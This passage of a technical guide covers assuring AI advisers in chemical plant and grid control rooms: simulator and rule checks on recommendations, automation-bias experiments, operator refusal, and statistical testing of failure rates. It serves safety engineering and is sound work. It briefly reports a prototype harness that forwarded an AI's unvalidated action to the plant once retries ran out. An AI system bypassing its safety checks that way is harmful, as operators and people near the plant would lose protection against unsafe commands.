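Now suppose the operator needs five minutes instead of two because two other alarms are sounding, which makes the total delay eight minutes. The mixture heats from 175 to 180 °C in five minutes, so the trip stops the feed three minutes before the extra cooling takes effect. If the trip valve sticks, the mixture reaches 183 °C by then. An eight-minute delay requires a threshold of 172 °C. Engineers should therefore set the threshold using the longest credible delay, measured in drills with a busy crew, because with an average delay the procedure would come too late about half the time.

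The rate of rise matters just as much. If the rate doubles steadily as the mixture warms from 175 to 180 °C, the warming takes about 3.6 minutes instead of five. A sensor that reads 2 °C low reduces the margin by another 2 °C. Lowering the threshold remedies either problem but gives the operator less time to work with the adviser.

### Trying a recommendation on a simulator

A physics model of the plant can predict what will happen next, which fixed bounds don't take into account. At the example reactor, the monitor would copy the current readings into the model and simulate the next 30 minutes twice, once with the recommended change and once without. *From Detection to Action* (2026) lists what such a check can examine, including whether any limit is broken, how long recovery takes and whether the valves would have to move too fast.

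One of the checks that Vyas and Mercangöz tested also rejects an action if it would use up much more of the safety margin than doing nothing would. The most extra margin an action may use is a fifth of the distance between the normal value and the limit. For the example reactor that distance is 30 °C, so the monitor would reject any recommendation that made the peak temperature more than 6 °C higher than it would be with no action.

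*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment on a simulated mixing unit with four tanks and a clogged pipe. A language model proposed actions, a simulator tested them, and failures went back to the model for another attempt. GPT-4o produced all 15 expected actions with one retry when it had a plain-text description of the plant, but 12 with six retries when it had the plant's simulation code instead.

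Gill and colleagues wrote that a person or a safety system must take over if the AI doesn't produce a valid action in time. But when their test program ran out of retries, it sent the current action to the plant anyway. An owner should look for similar shortcuts in any product developed from a prototype.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared several checks on their 20 fault scenarios. The table shows how many scenarios ended in a stop with each check, compared with 18 when nobody intervened. In "Same model reviews", a second call to the same language model approved or rejected each action. The rule checks required the agent to cite trusted evidence, identify the hazard and follow the operating procedure.

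| Model | No check | Same model reviews | Simulator | Rule checks | Rule checks and simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The simulator clearly helped only in the first row, where the agent could intervene every five minutes and so had more chances to do harm. Rule checks helped the weakest model most, possibly because filling in the required record steered it towards a usable command. Asking a model to review its own proposals twice made results worse. Each combination ran once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026.

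The conditions also favoured the simulator. It was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including the hidden fault, and because the clock was paused, the time it took did not count. With GPT-5 nano, a decision with the simulator check took 118 or 167 seconds on average, depending on the set-up. In 167 seconds, the mixture in the example reactor could warm by almost 3 °C, so the result would be out of date.

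Simulators also differ from the plants they model. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* says that a simulated test guarantees nothing until engineers know how far the simulator's predictions depart from real outcomes. If past predictions for the example reactor were wrong by up to 4 °C, the monitor's limit on the predicted rise should be lowered from 6 °C to 2 °C.

### Advice that is within bounds but wrong

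One scenario shows that checking bounds would not catch every harmful change. A drum in the simulated plant was leaking, and the unchecked GPT-5 nano agent lowered the target for the drum's level. The new target was within its permitted range, but it made the controller draw off even more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, whereas it would have run for about 46 if the agent had done nothing.

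The simulator avoided this mistake and selected other changes that kept the plant running, but only because its copy of the plant included the leak. In a real plant, a person or a diagnostic tool has to identify the leak first. When Vyas and Mercangöz tested their diagnostic tools on the 20 scenarios, a rule-based tool ranked a true fault first in 14 and GPT-5 nano in 15. A simulator that relied on either tool would have started from the wrong fault in at least a quarter of the scenarios.

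Suppose scale has built up unnoticed in the example reactor's cooling jacket, so the normal feed now needs 47 litres of water a minute instead of 40. The adviser recommends 45 litres, which is within its tested range and above the limiter's minimum. The simulator still models a clean jacket, so it predicts a steady temperature. The recommendation passes every check, and the mixture begins to warm. The monitor could reject the recommendation only if it took the scale into account, and an owner who knew about the scale would correct the minimum flow. Adelard notes more generally that a wrong but highly plausible output is difficult to distinguish from a right one.

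Some wrong advice contains no setting to check, such as the diagnosis that sends a technician to inspect a working temperature sensor. The switching threshold can still limit the delay this causes. If the mixture is warming at 1 °C a minute, it reaches the 175 °C threshold ten minutes after the alarm, while the technician is still checking the sensor. The monitor then withdraws the diagnosis and directs the operator to the written procedure, even though it has not detected that the diagnosis was wrong.

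## The operator between advice and action

When a wrong recommendation passes every automatic check, the operator is the last safeguard before it changes the plant. The operator can reliably stop bad advice only if four conditions hold, although suppliers often say an AI adviser is safe because a person makes the decisions.

| Condition | How it can fail at the example reactor |
|---|---|
| Time to check and act | The adviser's diagnosis arrives eight minutes after the alarm |
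| Independent information | The adviser and the operator's display use the same temperature sensor |
| Skill to judge the advice | The operator has not diagnosed a cooling fault unaided for two years |
| Authority and willingness to refuse | A manager wants a written reason whenever the operator rejects an energy-saving setting |

Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. An operator with an hour to spare still can't catch a sensor fault if every available reading comes from the faulty sensor.

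The layer of protection analysis assumes 0.5 upsets a year. If that figure is for an operator who accepts every recommendation, the operator would have to refuse 82 per cent of the harmful ones to reach the 0.09 a year that the reactor can tolerate without a limiter. In some of the best-known experiments, people refused fewer than half.

### Time to check and act

If the adviser takes eight of the 15 minutes between the alarm and the trip to make its diagnosis, the operator has seven left. The operator needs four of those to carry out the first step of the procedure and wait for the extra water to work. The remaining three minutes are for deciding whether the diagnosis is right, which is enough time to look at a second gauge but not to send a technician, who needs 12.

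Published guidance varies on how much time an operator must have for their response to count as a safeguard. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's 2001 book on layer of protection analysis uses a minimum of 10 minutes for a simple, well-documented action with a clear signal, and 40 minutes for a response to an alarm from the ordinary control system. Under British nuclear guidance, fast-acting protection systems should need no human help for about the first 30 minutes.

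The reactor's 15 minutes meet only the ten-minute minimum, and the seven minutes left after the diagnosis fall short of it. That minimum is meant for a clear signal and a simple action. It does not fit an operator waiting for software to explain the alarm well, even if the owner counts the full 15 minutes on the grounds that reading the diagnosis is part of the response.

The better remedy is for the operator to take a protective step at once and consult the adviser afterwards. The owner has to choose that step carefully, because in some reactors extra cooling slows the reaction so much that unreacted feed builds up and later reacts all at once. Stopping the feed may be the safer first step, even though the plant loses production whenever the alarm is false.

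### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the adviser wrongly blames a faulty temperature sensor and the operator leaves the cooling alone. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the adviser did not point it out. The operator might overlook a falling water flow because the adviser's screen shows no warning.

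People can also rely on an aid too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this disuse and notes that false alarms often cause it. An operator who has stopped reading the adviser's warnings misses the correct ones too.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey as explaining over-reliance as a problem of how people allocate attention. Checking less can be a sensible response to a good adviser. At the example reactor's assumed rate of 0.5 upsets a year, checking finds something dangerous about once every two years, and a busy operator has more urgent uses for that time. An adviser that rarely fails also gives operators little practice in refusing its advice.

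### Experiments with wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions, while others had only the gauges. Both groups had gauges that were always correct. Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed 65 per cent of the computer's wrong recommendations, even though the gauges contradicted them.

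Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The 25 airline pilots missed about 55 per cent of the automation failures that nothing alerted them to. Nearly all shut down an engine after a false fire message, although other instruments showed no fire.

Medical experiments have measured how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

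| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, so the table overstates the harm from wrong suggestions compared with working unaided. Still, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

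Language models can have the same effect on trained users. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The group given deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the group given error-free advice.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by working quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Control-room operators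 also have a stake in the result. But so do pilots and radiologists, who still show the bias, so professional experience probably reduces it without removing it.

AI support can also improve performance overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct feedback raised the accuracy of people interpreting X-rays by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss 9.6. On these numbers, an aid improves average accuracy if it is right more than about a quarter of the time, or 43 per cent for students. A plant owner should not judge an aid by such an average, because one accepted error could do far more harm than several correct suggestions prevent.

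The effort needed to disagree with an AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) concludes that the effect may depend on the task. An owner therefore can't assume that an unhurried crew will catch errors or that a hurried one will miss them.

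### Whether explanations help

Explanations from the adviser can increase over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, and they reduce it mainly when checking an answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. The X-ray feedback included heatmaps marking the areas of an image that influenced the model, yet people still became less accurate when the AI was wrong.

At the example reactor, suppose the adviser diagnoses a blocked filter "because the readings resemble earlier blockages". The operator cannot check this in three minutes. If the screen instead shows that the water flow fell from 50 to 31 litres a minute some 20 minutes before the alarm, the operator can compare this with a separate flow gauge in seconds. The second explanation is useful because the operator can check it against evidence outside the adviser.

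Adelard considers current AI unable to meaningfully explain why it produced a particular output, although some simpler models, such as decision trees, are easier to follow. A language model can list reasons, but those reasons are also generated text and may be as wrong as the diagnosis. Owners should therefore specify what each explanation is for. An operator responding to an alarm needs readings to check, while an investigator needs a record of the data and the model version.

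### Why most warnings can be false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false warnings if faults are rare enough. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is a fault, and a detector catches 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal cases. In 100,000 cases, it catches 99 of the 100 faults and gives 999 false alarms in the 99,900 normal cases. Only 99 of its 1,098 warnings, about 9 per cent, are right.

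In general, if p is the share of cases that are faults, d the share of faults detected and f the share of normal cases that cause a false alarm, then

share of warnings that are right = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table shows what happens when one number changes.

| Change | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The detector catches every fault | 9% |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% of normal cases | 50% |
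| 1 case in 5 is a fault, instead of 1 in 1,000 | 96% |

Operators can trust a detector's warnings much more if it raises fewer false alarms or if they consult it when faults are more likely. Catching the last few faults makes almost no difference to that trust. If a detector monitors normal running all day, 10 out of 11 warnings may be false. The same detector's warnings may nearly all be correct when the operator consults it after an alarm, because real faults are far more common then. This holds only if the detector uses different evidence than the alarm does.

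Suppliers should state how many warnings a shift will receive and what share will be right. A detector that is "99 per cent accurate" could still give so many false warnings that crews learn to ignore it within a month. The figure may also overstate how well the detector will perform in the plant, because the test data may contain many more faults than the plant does.

### Überlingen: two instructions in conflict

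An operator may get conflicting advice from the written procedure, a colleague and an AI system, so someone must decide in advance which takes priority. The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 shows why.

A Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same height. Both had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which coordinates the two aircraft so that one climbs and the other descends. The Swiss air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew continued to follow the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, and all 71 people on board died.

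German investigators found that the international rules, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an addition. Two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other after a similar conflict in January 2001. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller says otherwise.

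TCAS deserved priority over the controller because it was coordinating both aircraft, and the controller did not know what it had commanded. A rule that the human should decide would not have helped, because humans did decide, and the controller was wrong when TCAS was right. A rule to choose the safer action would also have failed, since both climbing and descending looked like ways to avoid a collision.

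The same reasoning leads to a different priority at the example reactor, where the alarm procedure should take precedence over the adviser until the temperature is back under control. The procedure has gone through a hazard analysis, whereas the adviser generates a new answer each time. The operator needs to know this priority before the alarm sounds. If the adviser attributes the alarm to a faulty sensor but the procedure requires stopping the feed, the operator should stop the feed first and check the sensor afterwards.

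### AI in grid control rooms

Power grid operators, often called dispatchers, balance supply and demand minute by minute and may receive advice just as often. In 2024, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations that discusses AI as support for these operators. They need support because NERC's standards alone run to 1,926 pages, and the number of energy emergency alerts at the most serious level rose from 6 in 2017 to 25 in 2023 (Choi, Jain and colleagues, *eGridGPT*, 2024).

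The proposed eGridGPT system combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid. It would read the relevant procedures, suggest actions, simulate the results and recommend the best option. The operator would make the final decision because eGridGPT has no legal accountability and cannot carry out its own suggestions. Those are good reasons to keep a person in charge, but they don't establish that the person can recognise a bad recommendation in time. The preliminary case study tested whether a language model could match equipment names between a live-operation database and a planning database, not whether operators could recognise bad recommendations.

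In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (2024), a later proposal, Choi, Jain and colleagues called for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight. Choi presented the laboratory's alarm tool, SEA-IT, in June 2026. According to Kroposki, in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, the tool runs on the utility's own computers because security rules do not currently allow cloud services for this work. Choi also lists obstacles to using AI in control rooms, including rare events that a model was not trained on and a shortage of training data.

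Kroposki describes floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. No operator can examine each of these, so a tool that groups them could save time for judgement. His example of SEA-IT in use is more worrying, because the tool offers yes-or-no prompts both for repeating a simulation and for changing generator output. Repeating a simulation does no harm if the advice is wrong, but changing generation affects the grid at once. An operator who has just approved several harmless prompts could easily approve the next one out of habit. A prompt for an action that changes the grid should look different and require the operator to check at least one reading from another source.

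Other projects are moving towards live advice. In April 2026, the American electricity research institute EPRI presented aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about alarms (EPRI, 2026). In July, the US Department of Energy was funding AI tools through its Genesis Mission to support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

California's grid operator, CAISO, uses AI daily for the slower task of reviewing requests to take power plants and lines out of service. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described the pilot in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* and said that operators would keep the final decision. According to Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, the system now analyses more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night. Staff see the supporting evidence and have hours to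 check it, which makes this a much better setting for human review than an alarm. But the same product includes an agent that continuously monitors critical outages and raises alerts that may allow much less time for review.

Khuhro works for OATI, which built the system, and gives figures for its speed but none for missed problems or wrong warnings. The panel he describes recommended comparing AI results with established methods and keeping people as a second line of defence against missed events. The comparison is sound advice, but the second line of defence works only if staff keep looking for problems that the nightly report does not mention, which is where errors of omission arise.

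*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to test AI decision support tools with grid operators. The tool in the study recommended actions to prevent overloads if a piece of equipment failed. The researchers measured how long the operator took, how much the operator changed the grid and how far equipment remained outside its limits. They assessed workload and trust with heart-rate measurements and questionnaires. The trial had one participant, so it demonstrates the test method but does not show how operators in general respond.

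Utilities may also struggle to learn from errors. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why.

### Loss of skill

An operator who diagnoses fewer faults alone may become worse at it, and so less able to judge the AI's advice. Direct evidence comes mainly from other professions. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The doctors found growths that can turn cancerous in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they carried out without it afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

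A 2014 study of airline pilots by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests that thinking skills are more at risk than manual ones. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand remained mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. An adviser takes over the same sort of thinking. After five years with an adviser, the example reactor's operator will still know how to open the cooling valve but may be slower to work out why the water flow is low.

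People can also learn an AI's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found, in experiments with a simulated medical task, that participants who had worked with a biased AI repeated its errors when they later worked alone. This is worse than forgetting, because the operator's unaided judgement would then agree with the AI when both are wrong. New operators are probably most at risk. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling they understood a subject well when they had learned the least.

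CIGRE, an international association of power system engineers, likewise warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid.

### Helping operators refuse bad advice

Asking operators to decide before they see the advice is among the better-supported measures. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged whether defendants were guilty and received wrong advice either before or after giving their own opinion. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before giving their opinion. The 150 participants in the first experiment were members of the public, so the size of the effect may not be the same in a control room. At the example reactor, the operator could carry out the protective step, then choose a suspected cause from a short list before opening the adviser's diagnosis.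 The operator can do this in perhaps 20 seconds, while the adviser is still working.

Screen design can make it easier for operators to disagree with the AI. The experiment with 2,784 participants suggests that refusing advice should take no more effort than accepting it. The screen should show independent readings beside the advice, and rejecting a recommendation should need no more paperwork than accepting one. Adelard wants operators to be able to question a result, trace the data behind it and return the system to a trusted state. It says operators must challenge the AI when something seems wrong, even if the investigation finds no error. That is difficult in a plant where managers count every rejected energy-saving recommendation against the shift.

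Operator training should include wrong advice from the system. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 participants and a simulated industrial process in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures were possible, though their checking was still sometimes insufficient. A plant's owner could repeat the exercise each year with plausible errors drawn from the plant's history, such as a cooling fault that the system misdiagnoses as a sensor fault.

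Operators also need regular practice without the adviser. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from studies of how skills decline rather than trials of ways to preserve them in control rooms, but such practice is inexpensive. Operators could work one shift a week without the adviser and diagnose at least some simulated faults alone.

A realistic drill should test whether all this works. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful model. Its 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, they had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while alarms flooded the screen, until a field operator could repair the cooling. There were four groups of 23. The second had better-organised alarms than the first, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also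 had AI support. Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of the AI from that of the other improvements, which comparing old and new control rooms would not do.

Amazu and colleagues also found that some measures from ordinary plant logs helped predict whether an operator would succeed. Their log measures included how quickly the operator reacted and which procedures and displays the operator opened. An owner can therefore look for signs of trouble without fitting the crew with eye trackers.

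For the example reactor, the drill should include wrong recommendations and record the operator's opinion before and after each one. These records show how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement, a measure described in *Stuck on Suggestions*. If the owner wants 95 per cent confidence that operators refuse at least 82 per cent of harmful recommendations, the operators must refuse 16 out of 16 in the drills, or 24 out of 25. The result probably still overstates how often operators would refuse harmful advice in the plant, because a crew in a simulator expects something to go wrong.

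## Testing the model and arguing the safety case

Drills show how often operators refuse bad advice, but the owner of the example reactor also needs to know how often the adviser gives it. Engineers can answer such questions about ordinary safety software largely by examining the program, but for a trained model they depend much more on tests. Because the number of tests they can run limits what they can claim, the rest of the safety case has to rely on the plant around the model.

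### How engineers justify ordinary safety software

The main requirement for the reactor's trip program is to shut the feed valve when the temperature reaches 180 °C. Engineers trace this requirement through the design to particular lines of code, which a colleague reviews. Testers try temperatures just below, at and just above 180 °C, because the code treats all values on one side of the limit alike. A coverage tool checks that the tests have run every branch of the program. If the program is short enough, engineers can also prove mathematically that it meets its specification.

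These methods are slow and expensive, but they have a good record. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements, although the industry uses very little formal proof. They attribute the accidents to wrong or incomplete requirements, as with the 737 MAX's dependence on a single sensor.

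Most of the steps fail, or become much weaker, for a trained model.

| Step | Trip program | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | One temperature, one action | "Name the likely cause", with no complete list of right answers |
| Tracing | Each requirement leads to identifiable code | Behaviour comes from data and is spread across the whole model |
| Review | A colleague can follow the logic | A colleague can read the training code, but not the reasons for an answer |
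| Coverage and boundary tests | Behaviour between tested values is predictable | The model may fail between tested values, far from any obvious boundary |
| Proof | Feasible for short programs | Feasible for some properties of some networks |
| Correction | Engineers fix the faulty lines and retest what they affect | Engineers retrain the model, and any answer may change |

Incomplete requirements cause the most trouble, because nobody can trace or prove an unwritten requirement. In practice the training data become the specification and may specify something nobody intended. Adelard gives the example of a model that should find abnormalities in X-rays but learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the abnormal ones.

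Engineers can still analyse the ordinary code that runs the model. According to Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), they can also use standard methods on most AI software that follows explicit logical rules. An owner with a well-understood process should therefore ask whether a rule-based adviser would be good enough.

### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose the adviser gives a dangerously wrong diagnosis with probability p each time an alarm sounds. The chance that it gets n alarms in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the PFD is below p, the owner needs a test that an adviser with a PFD of p would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time:

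(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p this is roughly 3 ÷ p. The last column of the table assumes the owner waits for real cooling failures at one reactor, which happen 0.1 times a year.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Years of waiting with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFD below 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 290 |
| PFD below 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 2,990 |
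| PFD below 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 29,950 |

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that write engineering models of systems. It found no failures in 604 cases, which implies a failure rate below about 0.5 per cent. This bound holds only for cases drawn from the tested mixture of four AI systems.

Recommendations during normal operation are more common than alarms, but they have to be much safer. Without a limiter, only about one in every 11,000 accepted recommendations can be allowed to cause a reactor upset. To show that the rate is this low, the owner needs about 33,000 recommendations in a row that cause no upset, which takes 33 years at 1,000 recommendations a year.

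A good adviser can fail a test that allows no mistakes. If its PFD is 0.005, half the permitted 0.01, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 alarms without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore sets two limits, one on the chance of accepting a bad system and one on the chance of rejecting a good one. To give this adviser a four in five chance of passing, the test needs nearly 2,000 alarms, with up to 12 wrong answers allowed.

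Engineers cannot numerically confirm extremely low failure rates for conventional software either, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) accepted in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. As a partial solution for conventional software, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) combines confidence that a program contains no faults with a limited record of failure-free use. A thousand test flights may justify operating a small fleet of an airliner type for the first six months, though not operating the type for its whole life. Failure-free flights in those six months then help to justify the next six.

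This method is of little help with a trained model. Adelard considers it effectively impossible to remove every error from such a model, so nobody can rely much on the chance that it has none. The record also starts again each time the model is retrained.

### When the results stop applying

The formula holds only if the test cases are drawn independently from the same mix as real cases, the system stays the same, and someone judges each answer correctly (Zhao, 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*).

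Rare emergencies are hard to cover with a representative mix. Suppose 199 of every 200 alarms have routine causes and one is the start of a runaway. An adviser that recognises every routine cause but never a runaway has a PFD of 0.005, which is below 0.01, yet it fails every time the vessel is in danger. The owner should test runaways separately, using at least 29 different ones to support a PFD below 0.1. These would have to come from a simulator or from the records of many plants.

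The mix of questions affects a model's accuracy even in routine work. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older model, scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. At those rates, the model would answer about 87 per cent of questions correctly for someone who asked nine-tenths of the first kind, and about 59 per cent for someone with the opposite mix.

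Similar test cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If 299 test alarms come from 30 incidents, and the adviser gets all the alarms in an incident right or all of them wrong, the owner has only 30 independent tests, which support a PFD below 0.1 rather than below 0.01. Reviewers' mistakes also weaken the evidence. If they miss half the wrong answers, 299 apparent successes support only a PFD below about 0.02, even if the tests are independent.

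After the test, the mix of alarms changes as scale builds up in the cooling jacket, sensors age and the plant buys feed from a new supplier. Retraining changes the system itself. With a language model, the form of the question can also matter. Zhao cites work in which changing the format of a prompt, but not its meaning, altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, another old model, by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models may be less sensitive to format, but the owner should still test the system on questions that operators type under pressure.

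Red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the adviser fail, finds faults but doesn't measure how often they cause failures. Zhao illustrates this with a study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) argues that, for safety-critical software, neither finding a failure nor searching without finding one gives a failure rate.

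### What more capable models change

The strongest models of late 2026 make fewer mistakes than those in much of the published research, so they are more likely to pass a fair test. An adviser with a PFD of 0.0005 has an 86 per cent chance of handling 299 alarms without failure, compared with 22 per cent for one with a PFD of 0.005. But even for the better adviser, passing that test supports only a claim that the PFD is below 0.01, because the number of tests needed depends on the PFD being claimed, not on the model's capability.

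A more capable model also does not provide 29 real runaways, prevent scale from building up in the jacket or stop a supplier from changing the model. Greater capability may make the remaining errors harder to catch. Zhao describes research on earlier models in which training to follow instructions produced more correct answers, but also fewer refusals and more plausible wrong answers.

Capable models can probably help most before the plant runs. They can draft hazard lists, generate unusual test cases and write conventional programs that engineers then review, test and perhaps prove correct. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to help greatly in turning the claims of a safety case into formal logic. However, if the same model also grades the adviser's answers, it may make the same mistakes as the adviser.

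### AMLAS stage by stage

AMLAS is the University of York's method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, which engineers repeat as they find problems. At the example reactor, the component could be a narrow model that picks the cause of a high-temperature alarm from a fixed list: pump fault, blocked filter, sensor fault, scaled jacket or unknown.

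1. Scoping. Safety engineers start with the plant's hazards and decide what the model must do to control them, given its surroundings. Equipment that does not use machine learning may reduce what they need from the model. They must also consider the operator, including automation bias.
2. Safety requirements. The engineers turn "help the operator find the cause" into something measurable, such as "label fewer than 1 in 10 cooling failures as sensor faults, even when a reading is wrong by 2 °C". General accuracy is not enough, because errors differ in their consequences. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30.
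3. Data management. The team specifies, collects and checks three separate sets of data: one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification.
4. Model learning. The developers train several candidate models, test them and choose one. They keep a log of their decisions, including how they avoided overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on anything new.
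5. Verification. People sufficiently independent of the developers try to break the model with data that the developers have never seen. They may also prove some properties mathematically, but must show that those properties matter in the plant.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and predict what wrong outputs it may produce. They also check during operation that their assumptions still hold. The model can first run in the background while the existing system stays in charge.

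The numerical targets in stage 2 should come from the needs of the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives one from a fault tree for aircraft taxiing. The component may miss a certain sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The paper then calculates how well the model must perform on each image to meet that limit.

Every stage also produces part of a written argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, reports that the method has 34 items of evidence. Producing them all is reasonable for a tool that influences the cooling but may be excessive for one that only reads out pump manuals.

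### Judging the data and repeating the tests

Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant data come from conditions like those in the plant. Accurate data have the right labels, which can be hard to determine. In one medical study they cite, errors fell by 30 per cent when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of a majority vote. Balance concerns how often each kind of case appears. In the training data for a model that predicts kidney failure, 93.6 per cent of patients were men, although doctors would also use the model for women.

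Covering every combination of conditions soon requires a large number of test cases. If the reactor's model has to distinguish five causes at four levels of feed, three water temperatures and three amounts of scale, there are 180 combinations, and testing each 29 times takes 5,220 cases. The owner will probably have to test some combinations less thoroughly, say which ones, and either explain why this is acceptable or withdraw the model in those conditions.

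Real plant data are the most relevant, but they contain few accidents. A simulator can produce any number of accidents, but they all reflect its simplifications. Adelard accepts that developers may include more examples of dangerous events than the plant would produce. That can help training, but a score on such a mixture is not a failure rate. To estimate the failure rate, testers have to weight each kind of case by how often it occurs in the plant.

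When ordinary software changes, engineers identify the affected parts and retest those. Adelard expects almost any change to a trained model's data or training process to require complete revalidation, because even reordering the same training data can alter the result. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to judge each of 299 alarms, one round takes about 100 hours, so monthly updates from the supplier would require about 1,200 hours of checking a year. The owner also needs fresh test cases each time, since developers who have seen the old ones can correct those answers without improving the model overall. For most plants, it makes more sense to freeze the version and update it once a year.

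### Why language models are harder to justify

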